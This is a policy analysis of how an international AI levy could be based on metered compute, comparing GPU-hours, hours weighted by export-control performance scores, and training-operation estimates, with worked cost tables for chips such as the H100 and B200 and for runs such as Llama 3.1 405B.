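# Metering Cloud Compute as the Base for an International AI Levy

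## What a compute levy would measure

A compute levy is a compulsory charge on the computing that artificial intelligence (AI) uses, with the proceeds going to a stated purpose. Researchers and officials have proposed several kinds of international agency to oversee AI. A levy could fund one much as fuel taxes fund highways in the United States, with heavier users contributing more and the money going into a dedicated fund. No such levy was in force by December 2026. Before introducing one, governments would need a way to measure AI computing and tie each measured quantity to a payer. They would also want a way to check each other's figures.

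### How companies produce and sell AI computing

In AI, "compute" means both computing power and its use. Most AI compute comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many arithmetic operations at the same time. Google's TPUs and other custom accelerators do the same job, so a levy would have to treat them the same way. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres, which provide electricity, cooling and fast network connections.

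The largest builders of data centres, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Newer "neo-cloud" companies and independent firms also build data centres. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, a 2026 white paper from the staff of Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the committee's senior Democrat, explains that the company that owns a data centre is not always the one that uses it. One company may own a data centre and run its own AI service there. Another may use part of its site and lease the rest to a direct competitor. A hyperscaler may own none of the site and instead commit, before construction starts, to lease every server there for many years.

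A developer, meaning a company that trains AI models, can run its work on machines it controls or rent time from a cloud provider, which sells computing over a network. Many customers further down the supply chain send text to a finished model and pay by the token instead of renting chips. A token is a unit of data that is often a word or part of one.

The computing consists of training and inference. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Inference runs the trained model to produce output, and it happens again with every query. Both depend on GPUs (Faivre and Cen, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), so a count of GPUs in use does not alone show which of the two they were doing.

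### The parts of a tax

The base of a tax is the quantity on which the law calculates the charge, such as litres of fuel or dollars of income. The taxable event is what makes the charge due, such as a sale or an hour of use. The party that owes the tax can differ from the party that remits it. With a sales tax, as Faivre and Cen point out, the buyer owes the tax and the seller remits it. A seller that must calculate the tax, collect it from the payer and remit it is a collection agent. The rate can be a fixed sum per unit or a percentage of value. Economists use the term incidence for who bears the cost once prices adjust, which may not be the party that owes the tax.

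Suppose a developer rents 10,000 GPUs from a cloud provider for 30 days. A GPU-hour is one GPU made available to a user for one hour, so the rental comes to 7.2 million GPU-hours. If the law charges one cent per GPU-hour, the developer owes $72,000. The base is the number of GPU-hours, the taxable event is the supply of a GPU for an hour, the payer is the developer and the collection agent is the cloud provider. If the law instead charges 0.1% of the bill, and the price is $3 per GPU-hour, the developer owes $21,600 on a bill of $21.6 million.

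The two versions of the levy need different evidence. A percentage charge needs an invoice, which doesn't exist when a company uses its own machines. A charge per unit can cover that company, but only if its compute use can be metered reliably.

An international body could in principle receive such a charge directly. The OECD's definition of a tax, which Faivre and Cen quote, covers compulsory payments to a "supranational authority" as well as to governments. But a new agency would have no tax inspectors, and member states would probably have to write the levy into national law and pass on the revenue.

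### Why compute attracts people looking for funds

An international AI agency would need a budget. The best-known model for such an agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposed an AI counterpart that would harmonise and monitor national rules. Political demand for such a body has grown since. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged member states to agree a global framework for AI risks within a year and to put independent oversight in place.

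The fullest treatment of that budget is Curl's *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (2024), which draws on the finances of 20 existing organisations. Curl sorts their income into three types: compulsory dues from member states, voluntary contributions, and earnings from an organisation's own activities. Voluntary contributions are the easiest to obtain and to lose. They supply over 75% of the World Health Organization's budget, and Curl reports that some observers blamed its slowness in declaring the coronavirus emergency on fear of losing Chinese contributions. An AI agency would face the same pressure more acutely, because almost any decision that seemed to favour the United States would upset China, and vice versa. Curl therefore argues that the agency should be able to perform its core functions even without any voluntary contributions.

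Compulsory dues are steadier, though the IAEA's recent experience shows their limits. In a statement on the agency's 2025 accounts, the EU expressed strong concern that €124.2 million in dues, nearly a third of the year's assessment, remained unpaid. A levy looks attractive by comparison because its income would rise with the industry's activity, but a government that withholds its dues could also withhold the levy's receipts. That may be harder to defend at home, since the government would be keeping money that its companies had paid for a named purpose.

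Curl's primer supplies the closest precedent for a tax on compute, though it does not propose such a tax. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping regulator, sets each member's dues by the tonnage of its merchant fleet, so a state pays according to its stake in the organisation's work. Compute could replace tonnage in two ways. States could owe dues in proportion to the computing on their territory, and the agency would then need only a national total from each. Or the companies that use the computing could pay, which would require a record for each company. The second version requires much more detailed measurement and is what people usually mean by a compute levy.

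Compute also has physical properties that make it easier to tax. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) compares it with carbon emissions and calls it "the input you can count". The comparison rests on the industry's physical size. The article cites an International Energy Agency estimate that data centres consumed about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and could pass 945 by 2030. According to *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), a handful of rich countries also hold most of the advanced chips, and users elsewhere have to rent them. Renting puts a cloud provider between the chips and their user. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), an early proposal for customer checks in the cloud, described the provider as a "natural checkpoint" for rules that apply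 above a set amount of compute.

Some ways of charging AI companies don't require metering. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends fees modeled on those in American drug regulation, where manufacturers have paid for the review of their products since 1992. AI companies would pay for their own evaluation without choosing the evaluator, and the fee would depend on the expected workload. This is simpler than a levy but raises less money. Curl estimates that compulsory audits of about 45 leading companies, at roughly $200,000 each, would bring in $10 million a year. An agency able to enforce standards would cost at least five times as much.

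*Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which the UN Secretary-General presented to the General Assembly that July, considers a broader base. It proposes a Global Fund for AI, initially of $1 billion to $3 billion, to help the least equipped countries obtain basic computing, data and skills. Under one option, a group of large technology platforms would donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of "relevant technology transactions". Raising $1 billion in a year would require $2 trillion of such transactions at the higher rate and $10 trillion at the lower.

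The report's precedent is the airline ticket charge that funds Unitaid, a global health initiative. The charge has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, or a little over $130 million a year on average, by adding a small sum to tickets that airlines already count and bill. The option for AI also relies on a small sum, but a voluntary one, which the Secretary-General describes as a donation rather than a tax. It would fail Curl's test for core functions because the platforms could stop giving. It is also meant for capacity-building, and the report does not propose using it to pay for inspectors.

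### Taxes on AI in the politics of 2026

Meanwhile, national politicians had taken up the taxation of AI, mostly out of concern about jobs and electricity bills. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) described Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposal to tax the energy that data centres use and Representative Greg Casar's call for a tax on tokens, which a House bill, H.R. 10044, has since taken up. Bramwell's *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers* (2026) reported that Wyden was promoting a data centre tax by October. Supporters think the industry gives little back. Ramzanali, in *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026), argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they make no profit, while five large companies that supply or distribute AI received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. The Information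 Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that a compute tax would raise the cost of using AI, slow productivity growth and drive data centres to countries such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates.

Two of the foundation's four arguments, on unemployment and on the shrinking tax base, are about replacing lost taxes on wages and do not apply to a small charge to fund an agency. The argument about relocation does apply, although companies would have less reason to move if many countries charged the same rate. None of these American proposals would send money to an international body, but they are useful here because legislators have had to write down what they would count.

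### How much a small charge could raise

The Wyden staff paper puts hyperscaler spending on data centres in 2026 at roughly $700 billion. A 0.1% charge on a base of that size would raise about $700 million a year.

For comparison, *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) sets the agency's regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, including €171.4 million for nuclear verification, the work an AI inspectorate would most resemble. Technical cooperation, voluntary contributions and unfunded activities bring the year's total to €759 million. The levy would exceed the regular budget unless the euro rose to about $1.58, well above where it has traded in recent years. The IAEA has also had to plan without an increase. In May 2026 the G-77, the main grouping of developing countries at the UN, observed that the draft budget for 2027 again made no allowance for rising prices, which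 it counted as another reduction of 3.8%.

Curl's cost ranges show how the necessary rate depends on what the agency does. The right-hand column divides each range by $700 billion.

| Function of the agency | Annual cost (Curl) | Rate needed on a $700 billion base |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5 million to $50 million | 0.0007% to 0.007% |
| Political coordination | $50 million to $500 million | 0.007% to 0.07% |
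| Enforcing standards | $50 million to $500 million | 0.007% to 0.07% |
| Managing systemic risk and crises | $100 million to $1 billion | 0.014% to 0.14% |
| Joint research | $1 billion to $10 billion | 0.14% to 1.4% |
| Sharing the benefits of AI | $1 billion to $10 billion | 0.14% to 1.4% |

These figures only indicate orders of magnitude. The $700 billion is what a few companies spend on data centres in one year, whereas a compute levy would apply to the use of the machines, which continues for years after purchase. The figure also leaves out smaller operators and includes computing unrelated to AI. Still, if the true base were only half as large, a 0.1% charge would yield $350 million, which would comfortably cover the IAEA's verification work. Curl thinks money is the lesser obstacle for an agency that enforces standards. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan largely control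 the hardware supply chain, and they have little reason to cede that control when they can act through their own export rules.

### Six premises

The case for a compute levy depends on six premises.

1. The quantity can be defined so that like use gives like readings. Two developers that do the same work should owe about the same, whichever chips or software they choose. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a policy institute, doubts that tokens pass even this first test. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), he asks how anyone would identify a single token when software can divide and rearrange data without limit.

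2. The parties agree which uses count. They must decide whether the levy covers training, inference or both, and where AI stops and ordinary computing begins. Faivre and Cen give the example of a search engine whose results later become training data, and ask whether the electricity behind those results is AI-related. States that answered differently would report totals that nobody could add together.

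3. Someone other than the payer records the quantity. A cloud provider has a commercial reason to count what it rents out, because its income depends on the count. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of cloud providers as intermediaries in AI regulation, includes compute accounting among the tasks whose technical feasibility it examines.

4. The record leads to an identifiable payer. An account number is enough for sending a bill. A tax authority needs to know which company stands behind the account, and whether several accounts belong to the same owner.

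5. Use outside the cloud market can be captured or safely left out. When a company runs its own AI service in its own data centre, the Wyden staff paper observes, the transactions are internal and produce no separate revenue. The staff would tax such sites on an imputed minimum that they calculate from costs. Leaving out a university's small cluster would lose little money. Leaving out the hyperscalers' own use might lose a large part of the base.

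6. An outsider can check the figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals rely on tools that do not yet exist at "governance grade", among them meters built into chips and methods of verification that protect commercial secrets.

The second premise is mainly a matter for negotiation, and evidence can settle little of it. The other five are claims about what companies can record and what others can confirm. How good the records have to be depends on their purpose. A treaty that limited dangerous training runs might fail because of one hidden run, but a levy that missed 5% of a $700 billion base would lose $35 million of its $700 million revenue and could still pay its inspectors. The incentive to cheat would also be modest, because a developer that concealed $1 billion of compute would save $1 million. Random error of this size is tolerable,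 but error that always favours the same companies or countries is more serious, because the others would soon ask why they were paying.

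## GPU-hours as the unit

Cloud providers already rent GPUs by time, so the GPU-hour is the most obvious unit for a compute levy. It measures how long a GPU is available, so an idle GPU counts in full. The unit depends only on the chip and the time, so nobody has to inspect what the customer is running. A government would still have to decide when a GPU counts as available and how to treat chips with very different computing power before writing the unit into law.

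### How a provider meters an hour

Customers usually rent an instance rather than a bare chip. An instance is a server, or part of one, with a fixed number of GPUs, and the provider records how long it runs. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents instances through its EC2 service. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance state changes*, billing begins when an instance finishes starting up and enters the "running" state. AWS then charges by the second, with a one-minute minimum, "even if the instance remains idle". Billing continues through reboots and ends when the customer stops or deletes the instance.

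These records are precise enough for a levy, but the billed hours include some rounding. A ten-second run is billed as a full minute. AWS also bills instances running SUSE Linux by the full hour, so a ten-minute run there would incur six times as much levy as the same run on most other systems. The levy should therefore use start and stop times instead of billed hours, although the difference is negligible for a job that lasts weeks.

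A tax authority would also want the same data from every provider, and an open standard for billing data already exists. The *FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification* (FOCUS, 2026), a Linux Foundation project now in version 1.4, gives providers a common set of columns to replace their own layouts and terms. Under FOCUS's *SKU Price Details*, a record can show an instance's type and its number of GPUs. Multiplying that number by the hours of use gives GPU-hours.

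The FOCUS standard would need tightening before a tax could depend on it. Providers "should" include the number of GPUs but don't have to. FOCUS has no standard field for the GPU model, so the authority would need a list matching each instance type to a chip. It also lets each provider choose its own unit of use. In an example from Microsoft, the same use of a machine appears as 0.24 blocks of 100 hours for pricing, as 24 hours of consumption, and as 6 "Normalized Hours" for a discount that covers machines of different sizes. All three figures are correct, so the levy's rules would have to specify which unit to use.

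### Interruptible capacity, shared chips and managed services

Providers sell spare machines at a discount on condition that they can take them back at short notice. The GPU is available until the provider reclaims it, so its hours are also counted from start to stop. The discount doesn't change an hourly levy but makes it a larger share of the bill. A levy of two cents is about 0.7% of a $3 hour and 2% of a $1 hour. If a provider waives the bill for a machine it reclaims early, the hours still count, but the authority would have to find them in the usage log because they wouldn't appear on the invoice.

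When customers share a chip, each should be charged for only a fraction of its GPU-hours, and the fractions should add up to one. Operators can divide Nvidia's main data-centre GPUs into as many as seven parts and give each part to a different customer. If every part counted as a GPU, one chip would produce seven GPU-hours in an hour. A similar problem arises when several customers run jobs on one cluster through software such as Kubernetes, which assigns jobs to machines. FOCUS supports records in which the provider splits the cost of a shared resource according to each user's consumption, and GPU-hours could be split the same way. The split matters only when the users are separate taxpayers, because a company that rents a whole cluster and shares it among its own teams owes the same total however it divides the hours.

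Customers of a managed service pay in tokens or credits and have no GPU made available to them, so the user for the levy is the company that runs the service. If that company rents its chips, the cloud provider has already metered them. If the cloud provider runs the service on its own chips, there is no rental, so the hours appear only in its internal records. FOCUS distinguishes the company that sells a service from the company that hosts it, which would help an authority avoid charging both for the same hour.

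### Reserved, allocated and busy hours

Suppose a developer reserves 1,000 GPUs for 30 days, starts instances on 800 of them, and keeps those 800 busy 60% of the time. An illustrative levy of two cents an hour would raise very different amounts depending on whether it applied to reserved, running or busy hours.

| Hours counted | Meaning | GPU-hours | Levy at 2 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved | The provider holds the GPU for this customer | 720,000 | $14,400 |
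| Allocated | An instance is running on the GPU | 576,000 | $11,520 |
| Busy | The GPU is processing a workload | 345,600 | $6,912 |

Busy hours come closest to measuring the computing that AI uses, but they are the hardest to count because a bill based on running time doesn't record them. The provider would have to read activity counters on its customers' chips, and the law would have to specify whether a chip waiting for data from another chip counts as busy.

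Billing records can support either of the other two counts. FOCUS's *Capacity Reservation Status* requires providers that report reservations to label each usage charge as "Used" or "Unused". AWS makes the same distinction. Its *CapacityReservationStatus* lists a reservation's total, remaining and used capacity, and Broadcom's *Capacity Reservation Usage Reporting*, a help page for cost-management software, shows unused AWS capacity under a separate usage type.

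Reserved hours that go unused can reasonably be counted because the provider can't rent those chips to anyone else, so they remain available to the customer. A fair objection is that an idle cluster does no computing, and many customers reserve more than they expect to need as a precaution. But a customer that leases an entire cluster for several years may manage the machines itself, in which case the provider knows when it handed the cluster over but not which chips are running. If only allocated hours counted, the largest customers would have to report their own use, while smaller ones would be charged based on the provider's measurements.

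Electricity regulation offers a precedent for charging for reserved capacity. Faivre and Cen describe an Ohio tariff under which large data centres must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they contract for, for up to 12 years, even if they consume less. They note that a tax on reserved capacity would encourage companies to keep their demand steady. A levy should probably count all reserved hours, used or not, plus the hours of instances that run without a reservation.

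FOCUS tracks discount commitments separately. In these, the customer promises to pay for a certain amount of use in return for a lower price. AWS, for example, bills for Reserved Instances until the end of their term, even if the customer has deleted the machines. Such a commitment doesn't necessarily reserve a particular chip, and the provider may have rented the chip to someone else, so a levy that also counted the unused commitment could charge for the same hour twice. The levy should also exclude a provider's unsold chips, since they have no user.

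### Why an hour on a new chip is worth more

The main defect of the GPU-hour is that it treats all GPUs alike. Nvidia's B200 has about 2.27 times the peak rate of its predecessor, the H100, which dates from 2022. A developer that runs 1,000 H100s for 30 days uses 720,000 GPU-hours and owes a levy of $14,400. The same job on 1,000 B200s, running at the same share of their peak rate, would take about 13 days and use about 317,000 GPU-hours, and the developer would owe about $6,300.

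The discount always goes to whoever has the newest chips. Universities and companies in poorer countries often keep older hardware for longer. On the A100, the H100's predecessor, the same nominal work would cost about $45,700. This one-sided error would make a levy hard to defend in an international negotiation. It would also erode revenue, because each new generation of chips would deliver more computing for the same payment.

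Charging a percentage of the rental price would correct some of this, since newer chips usually cost more per hour. Faivre and Cen think a percentage may be more natural for rented compute because the price reflects how valuable the compute is. But companies that use their own machines have no invoice, so the levy still needs a physical measure of how powerful each chip is.

### Weighting hours by total processing performance

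US export controls already contain such a measure, total processing performance (TPP). The April 2024 text of the rules, available from GovInfo, the US government's publications service, defines it as:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for an operation that multiplies two numbers and adds a third. AI computation consists largely of this operation. Chip makers count it as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers multiplied. For a chip with several processing units, the TPP is the sum over all of them.

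TPP multiplies operations per second by bit length because chips work faster on shorter numbers. Many can perform twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so a raw count of operations would double when the user switched from 16 bits to 8. Multiplying by the bit length cancels this change. In the rule's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits give a TPP of 4,800 (600 × 8), and so do 300 trillion at 16 bits (300 × 16).

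American regulators had faced this problem before. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), short numbers had inflated an earlier export-control score, so the government replaced it with one that counted only double-precision arithmetic, which uses 64-bit numbers. The new score suited the supercomputers of the time, but it would miss most of the work AI chips do, which uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer.

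Even a simple formula leaves room for dispute. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced TPP after companies complained that the previous measure, "bits x TOPS", could be calculated in several ways. The new definition settles most of the remaining choices. It uses the highest rate the manufacturer claims and, if different number formats give different scores, the highest score. It also excludes gains from sparsity, a technique that lets a chip skip some of the zeros in its data. Nvidia's headline figures for the H100 assume sparsity and are twice the "dense" rate, so an authority that used Nvidia's headline figure and another maker's dense figure would overstate Nvidia's chips by a factor of two in the comparison.

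The authority would choose a reference chip and weight each GPU-hour by the ratio of the chip's TPP to the reference chip's. The table uses the H100 as the reference and Nvidia's dense 16-bit rates for the main server versions of its chips. Every row represents the same nominal work.

| Chip | Peak rate at 16 bits (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Weight | GPU-hours | Levy without weights | Levy with weights |
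|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 0.32 | 2,283,000 | $45,700 | $14,400 |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 1.00 | 720,000 | $14,400 | $14,400 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 2.27 | 317,000 | $6,300 | $14,400 |

The list of weights would have to specify the exact version of each chip, because Nvidia also sells the H100 as a plug-in card with a peak rate about a quarter lower. Otherwise the arithmetic is easy to add to existing systems. Cloud billing can already convert between machines of different sizes, as Microsoft does with its normalized hours, and officials have begun to add up TPP across chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an exporter to show that the combined TPP of the chips it sends to China under the policy is no more than 50% of the combined TPP of the same product shipped to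 American customers.

A weighted levy would also avoid a problem with the export rules. Buyers could get around a limit per chip by combining many smaller chips, so in 2023 the Bureau added a limit on performance per square millimetre of chip. Combining smaller chips would not reduce a weighted levy, because the total charge for two chips of half the power would be the same as for one chip of full power.

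The rule about the highest score could overcharge some developers in future. Nvidia's B300 performs 4-bit operations at about three times its 8-bit rate, compared with twice for the B200. This makes its TPP about 50% higher than the B200's, although it is hardly faster at 8 or 16 bits. A developer that trained models in 8-bit numbers would therefore pay about 50% more on B300s than on B200s for the same work. The authority could avoid this by fixing one format for all chips, but it would have to revise the choice as practice changed.

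### Where the weighted hour fails

TPP measures a chip's peak performance, so a levy on TPP-weighted hours is a charge on capacity. A customer who reserves a B200 cluster and leaves it idle for a month owes 2.27 times as much as one who does the same with an H100 cluster with the same number of chips. That is harsh on the customer but consistent with counting reserved hours.

Work that depends on memory is a more serious problem. When a language model writes text, the chip must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory, and it often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. Its speed then depends on memory bandwidth (the amount of data it can move per second), which TPP does not measure. This hardly matters when comparing the H100 and the B200, because the B200 has about 2.4 times the bandwidth, close to the increase in TPP. But the H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and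 about 43% more bandwidth, so a job limited by memory would finish sooner on the H200 and incur about 30% less levy.

The H20 shows how far the two measures can diverge. Nvidia designed this chip for China after the 2023 rule, and its TPP of 2,368 is just below one of the rule's thresholds, 2,400. Its weight would be only 0.15, but it has more bandwidth than the H100. On a job limited purely by bandwidth, the levy for the same output would be about an eighth of the H100's. A levy based on TPP alone would therefore give chip makers a reason to build more chips like the H20, though probably not a strong one at two cents an hour.

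Under the Bureau's January 2026 rule, a chip qualifies for the more lenient review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A levy could also account for memory by averaging a chip's TPP and bandwidth, each relative to the H100. The H20's weight would then rise from 0.15 to about 0.67. This would overcharge anyone who used the H20 for work limited by arithmetic speed, but few companies would choose it for that.

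The TPP formula relies on the manufacturer's published specifications, but some custom chips, built only for the company's own use, have none. The Bureau of Industry and Security now requires independent laboratories to test chips before they leave the United States for China under the new policy. The laboratory must have no financial stake in the sale. It can choose a sample from each batch, and it confirms that TPP and memory bandwidth do not exceed the stated figures. A levy needs the same check, because its payers would also gain by understating performance. It would also need laboratories outside the United States, since the American rule accepts only those with headquarters there and other governments might not trust them. To encourage companies to cooperate, the authority could assign a chip the weight of the most powerful one on the market until the company submitted it for testing.

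### Other work on the same chips

Film studios render images on GPUs, and scientists use them to model the climate or simulate molecules, but a count of GPU-hours does not show what the chips were used for. The US export rules avoid part of this problem by exempting chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, unless their total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it did not want the controls to cover more and more ordinary chips as those chips improved. A levy could use the same exemption to leave out most gaming and office computers, but it would still count the hours a climate model ran on H100s.

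Weighting makes the problem worse for some scientists. Many simulations need 64-bit arithmetic, for which the B200 peaks at about 40 trillion operations per second, compared with 67 trillion for the H100. A weighted levy would charge roughly four times as much per unit of 64-bit work on the B200 as on the H100.

The authority could exempt work that isn't AI, but then someone would have to establish what each customer was running. Faivre and Cen expect companies to relabel as much of their activity as they can. They suggest relying instead on how a company markets itself, so a company that sells AI products would pay on all its data-centre activity. This would leave out the film studio and most university laboratories, but also a bank that trained large models for its own use and never advertised them.

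A simpler approach would be to count every hour on the listed chips and give each payer an annual allowance. Without an allowance, a laboratory that ran 64 H100s all year would use about 561,000 GPU-hours and owe $11,200. If the first million weighted hours were free, it would owe nothing, and neither would anyone else with fewer than about 114 H100s in constant use. A company that ran 100,000 H100s all year would save $20,000 on a bill of $17.5 million. Large users would still pay the levy on rendering and simulations, at less than 1% of a typical rental price. Providers would need to be able to tell when several accounts belonged to the same owner, because otherwise a large company could claim the allowance many times.

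## Operations performed and the size of a training run

A levy could charge for the operations that chips perform rather than for their capacity, which is what a levy on weighted GPU-hours charges for. No levy would then be due on an idle cluster, and the levy on a job would be the same whichever chips ran it. The unit would be the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. The largest training runs take more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) FLOPs.

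The EU's AI Act and laws in California and New York already count training operations to decide which models need closer oversight, and EU officials have had to spell out what belongs in the count and how to estimate it. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin and colleagues rate a tax on FLOP "high" for auditability, the same rating they give a tax on tokens. But cloud providers don't meter operations the way they meter hours, so someone has to estimate the total from the design of the model or the use of the chips.

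### Estimating operations from the model

When a language model processes a token, the chip multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a sum. This forward pass takes two operations per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, in which the software works out how to change the parameters to reduce the model's error. The backward pass takes about four operations per parameter: two to find how the parameter affected the error, and two to carry the error back to the previous layer of the model. The total is six, which gives the standard formula:

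**training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends this formula for most training. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient test because Meta published unusually full details. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the model has 405 billion parameters and that Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.79 × 10^25 operations, which matches Meta's figure of 3.8 × 10^25.

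The distinction between active and total parameters matters because many newer models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.29 × 10^24 operations. Using all 671 billion parameters would give a figure 18 times as high. The error would be larger for Trinity Large, a more recent model that uses 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, reports that the model was trained on 17 trillion tokens, using 1.3 × 10^24 operations. The total parameter count would give 4.1 × 10^25.

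The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define the parameter count as the total, but give the formula only for dense models, in which every token passes through every parameter. A tax law would have to specify active parameters and count tokens each time the model trains on them. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model trained on a set of 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion tokens.

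The formula also leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. Attention adds operations equal to the formula's total multiplied by roughly the length of the text in tokens divided by 12 times the model's width, which is the number of values that represent each token. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, so attention adds about 4% on texts of 8,192 tokens and 67% on texts of 131,072. Meta used the longer texts for only about 5% of the training. Erben and colleagues cite a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25 operations, about 7% above the formula's total.

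That correction is small, but it would grow if developers trained mainly on long texts. The Commission's guidelines treat attention as negligible if the number of parameters is well above one-twelfth of the text length. For a text length of 131,072, that threshold is about 11,000 parameters. Every modern language model has far more, so the test does not help decide when to ignore the correction. The Commission seems to have confused the number of parameters with the width, which is what matters in the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues that the guidelines cite.

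The formula can overstate the operations used in fine-tuning, because developers often freeze part of a model and train only the rest. Erben and colleagues explain that a frozen parameter takes about four operations per token instead of six, because the software doesn't have to work out how to change it.

### Estimating operations from the chips

The other method starts from the hardware:

**training operations = number of chips × seconds of use × peak rate × utilisation**

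Utilisation is the share of their peak rate that the chips achieve. It stays well below 100% because the chips have to wait for data, and Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%.

Meta reports 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s for pretraining, the main stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips but the same peak rate at 8 and 16 bits. Nvidia gives the H100's peak as 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Dividing the formula's total by the chip time gives the implied average speed of each chip.

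| Run | Operations by the formula | GPU-hours | Average rate per chip (trillion per second) | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.79 × 10^25 | 30.84 million | 341 | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (pretraining) | 3.29 × 10^24 | 2.664 million | 343 | 35% |

Both results fall well inside the normal range, so the published figures are at least consistent. A levy of $16,000 per 10^24 operations would cost Meta about $607,000 for its run and DeepSeek about $52,600. The hourly levy, at two cents per GPU-hour, would cost them $617,000 and $53,300, so the choice of unit makes little difference for these two runs.

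The two methods agree less closely in a larger sample of 23 estimates, where Erben and colleagues find that they differ by a factor of 1.4 on average. The gap can be much larger for small models. The Commission estimates that an unnamed model with a billion parameters took 6.5 × 10^23 operations, based on 370,000 H100-hours and an assumed utilisation of 50%. The description fits Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, for which *UberWeb* calculates 5.4 × 10^22 from the formula, a twelfth as much. Meta trained this model partly on the outputs of larger ones, and the hours may include running them. But if the formula is right about the model itself, training it used only about 4% of the chips' peak rate over those hours. The two estimates also fall on opposite sides of 10^23, the level above which the Commission generally treats a language model as "general-purpose".

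### Which peak rate and which utilisation

A utilisation figure can be interpreted only if the peak rate used to calculate it is known. Meta reports 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B at different stages, measured against the 16-bit peak. Nvidia gives the H100's 8-bit peak as 1,979 trillion operations per second, twice the 16-bit rate, so utilisation for the same work would be about 20% if measured against the 8-bit peak. DeepSeek's run is harder to classify because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers and some of it in longer ones. Its utilisation is 35% measured against the 16-bit peak and 17% against the 8-bit peak.

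Either percentage gives the right total if the estimator pairs it with the right peak. Erben and colleagues tell developers to use the peak for the number format in which they trained. The Commission's formula uses the chip's "peak theoretical performance" without specifying a number format, so an estimator could pair a percentage with the wrong peak.

Utilisation has several meanings. Meta's figure is model FLOP utilisation, which is the number of operations the model requires divided by the number the chips could have done in the same time. Hardware counters can come closer to measuring the operations the chips carried out, including any that the software repeats. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool reports "GPU utilisation" as the share of time in which the chip was running anything at all, which can be close to 100% during training. The Commission asks for "GPU utilisation" without saying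 which kind.

The table applies these readings to the Llama run, with the same charge of $16,000 per 10^24 operations.

| Calculation | Operations | Levy |
|---|---|---|
| Formula: 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.79 × 10^25 | $607,000 |
| Detailed count with attention | 4.06 × 10^25 | $650,000 |
| GPU-hours × 16-bit peak × 41% | 4.50 × 10^25 | $720,000 |
| The same, less 10% for interruptions | 4.05 × 10^25 | $648,000 |
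| GPU-hours × 8-bit peak × 41% | 9.01 × 10^25 | $1,441,000 |
| GPU-hours × 16-bit peak × 100% | 1.10 × 10^26 | $1,757,000 |

The last two rows show mistakes that are easy to make. The fourth row allows for time lost to faults and maintenance. Meta spent just over 90% of the elapsed time on useful training, and its utilisation figures cover only the time when the chips were working.

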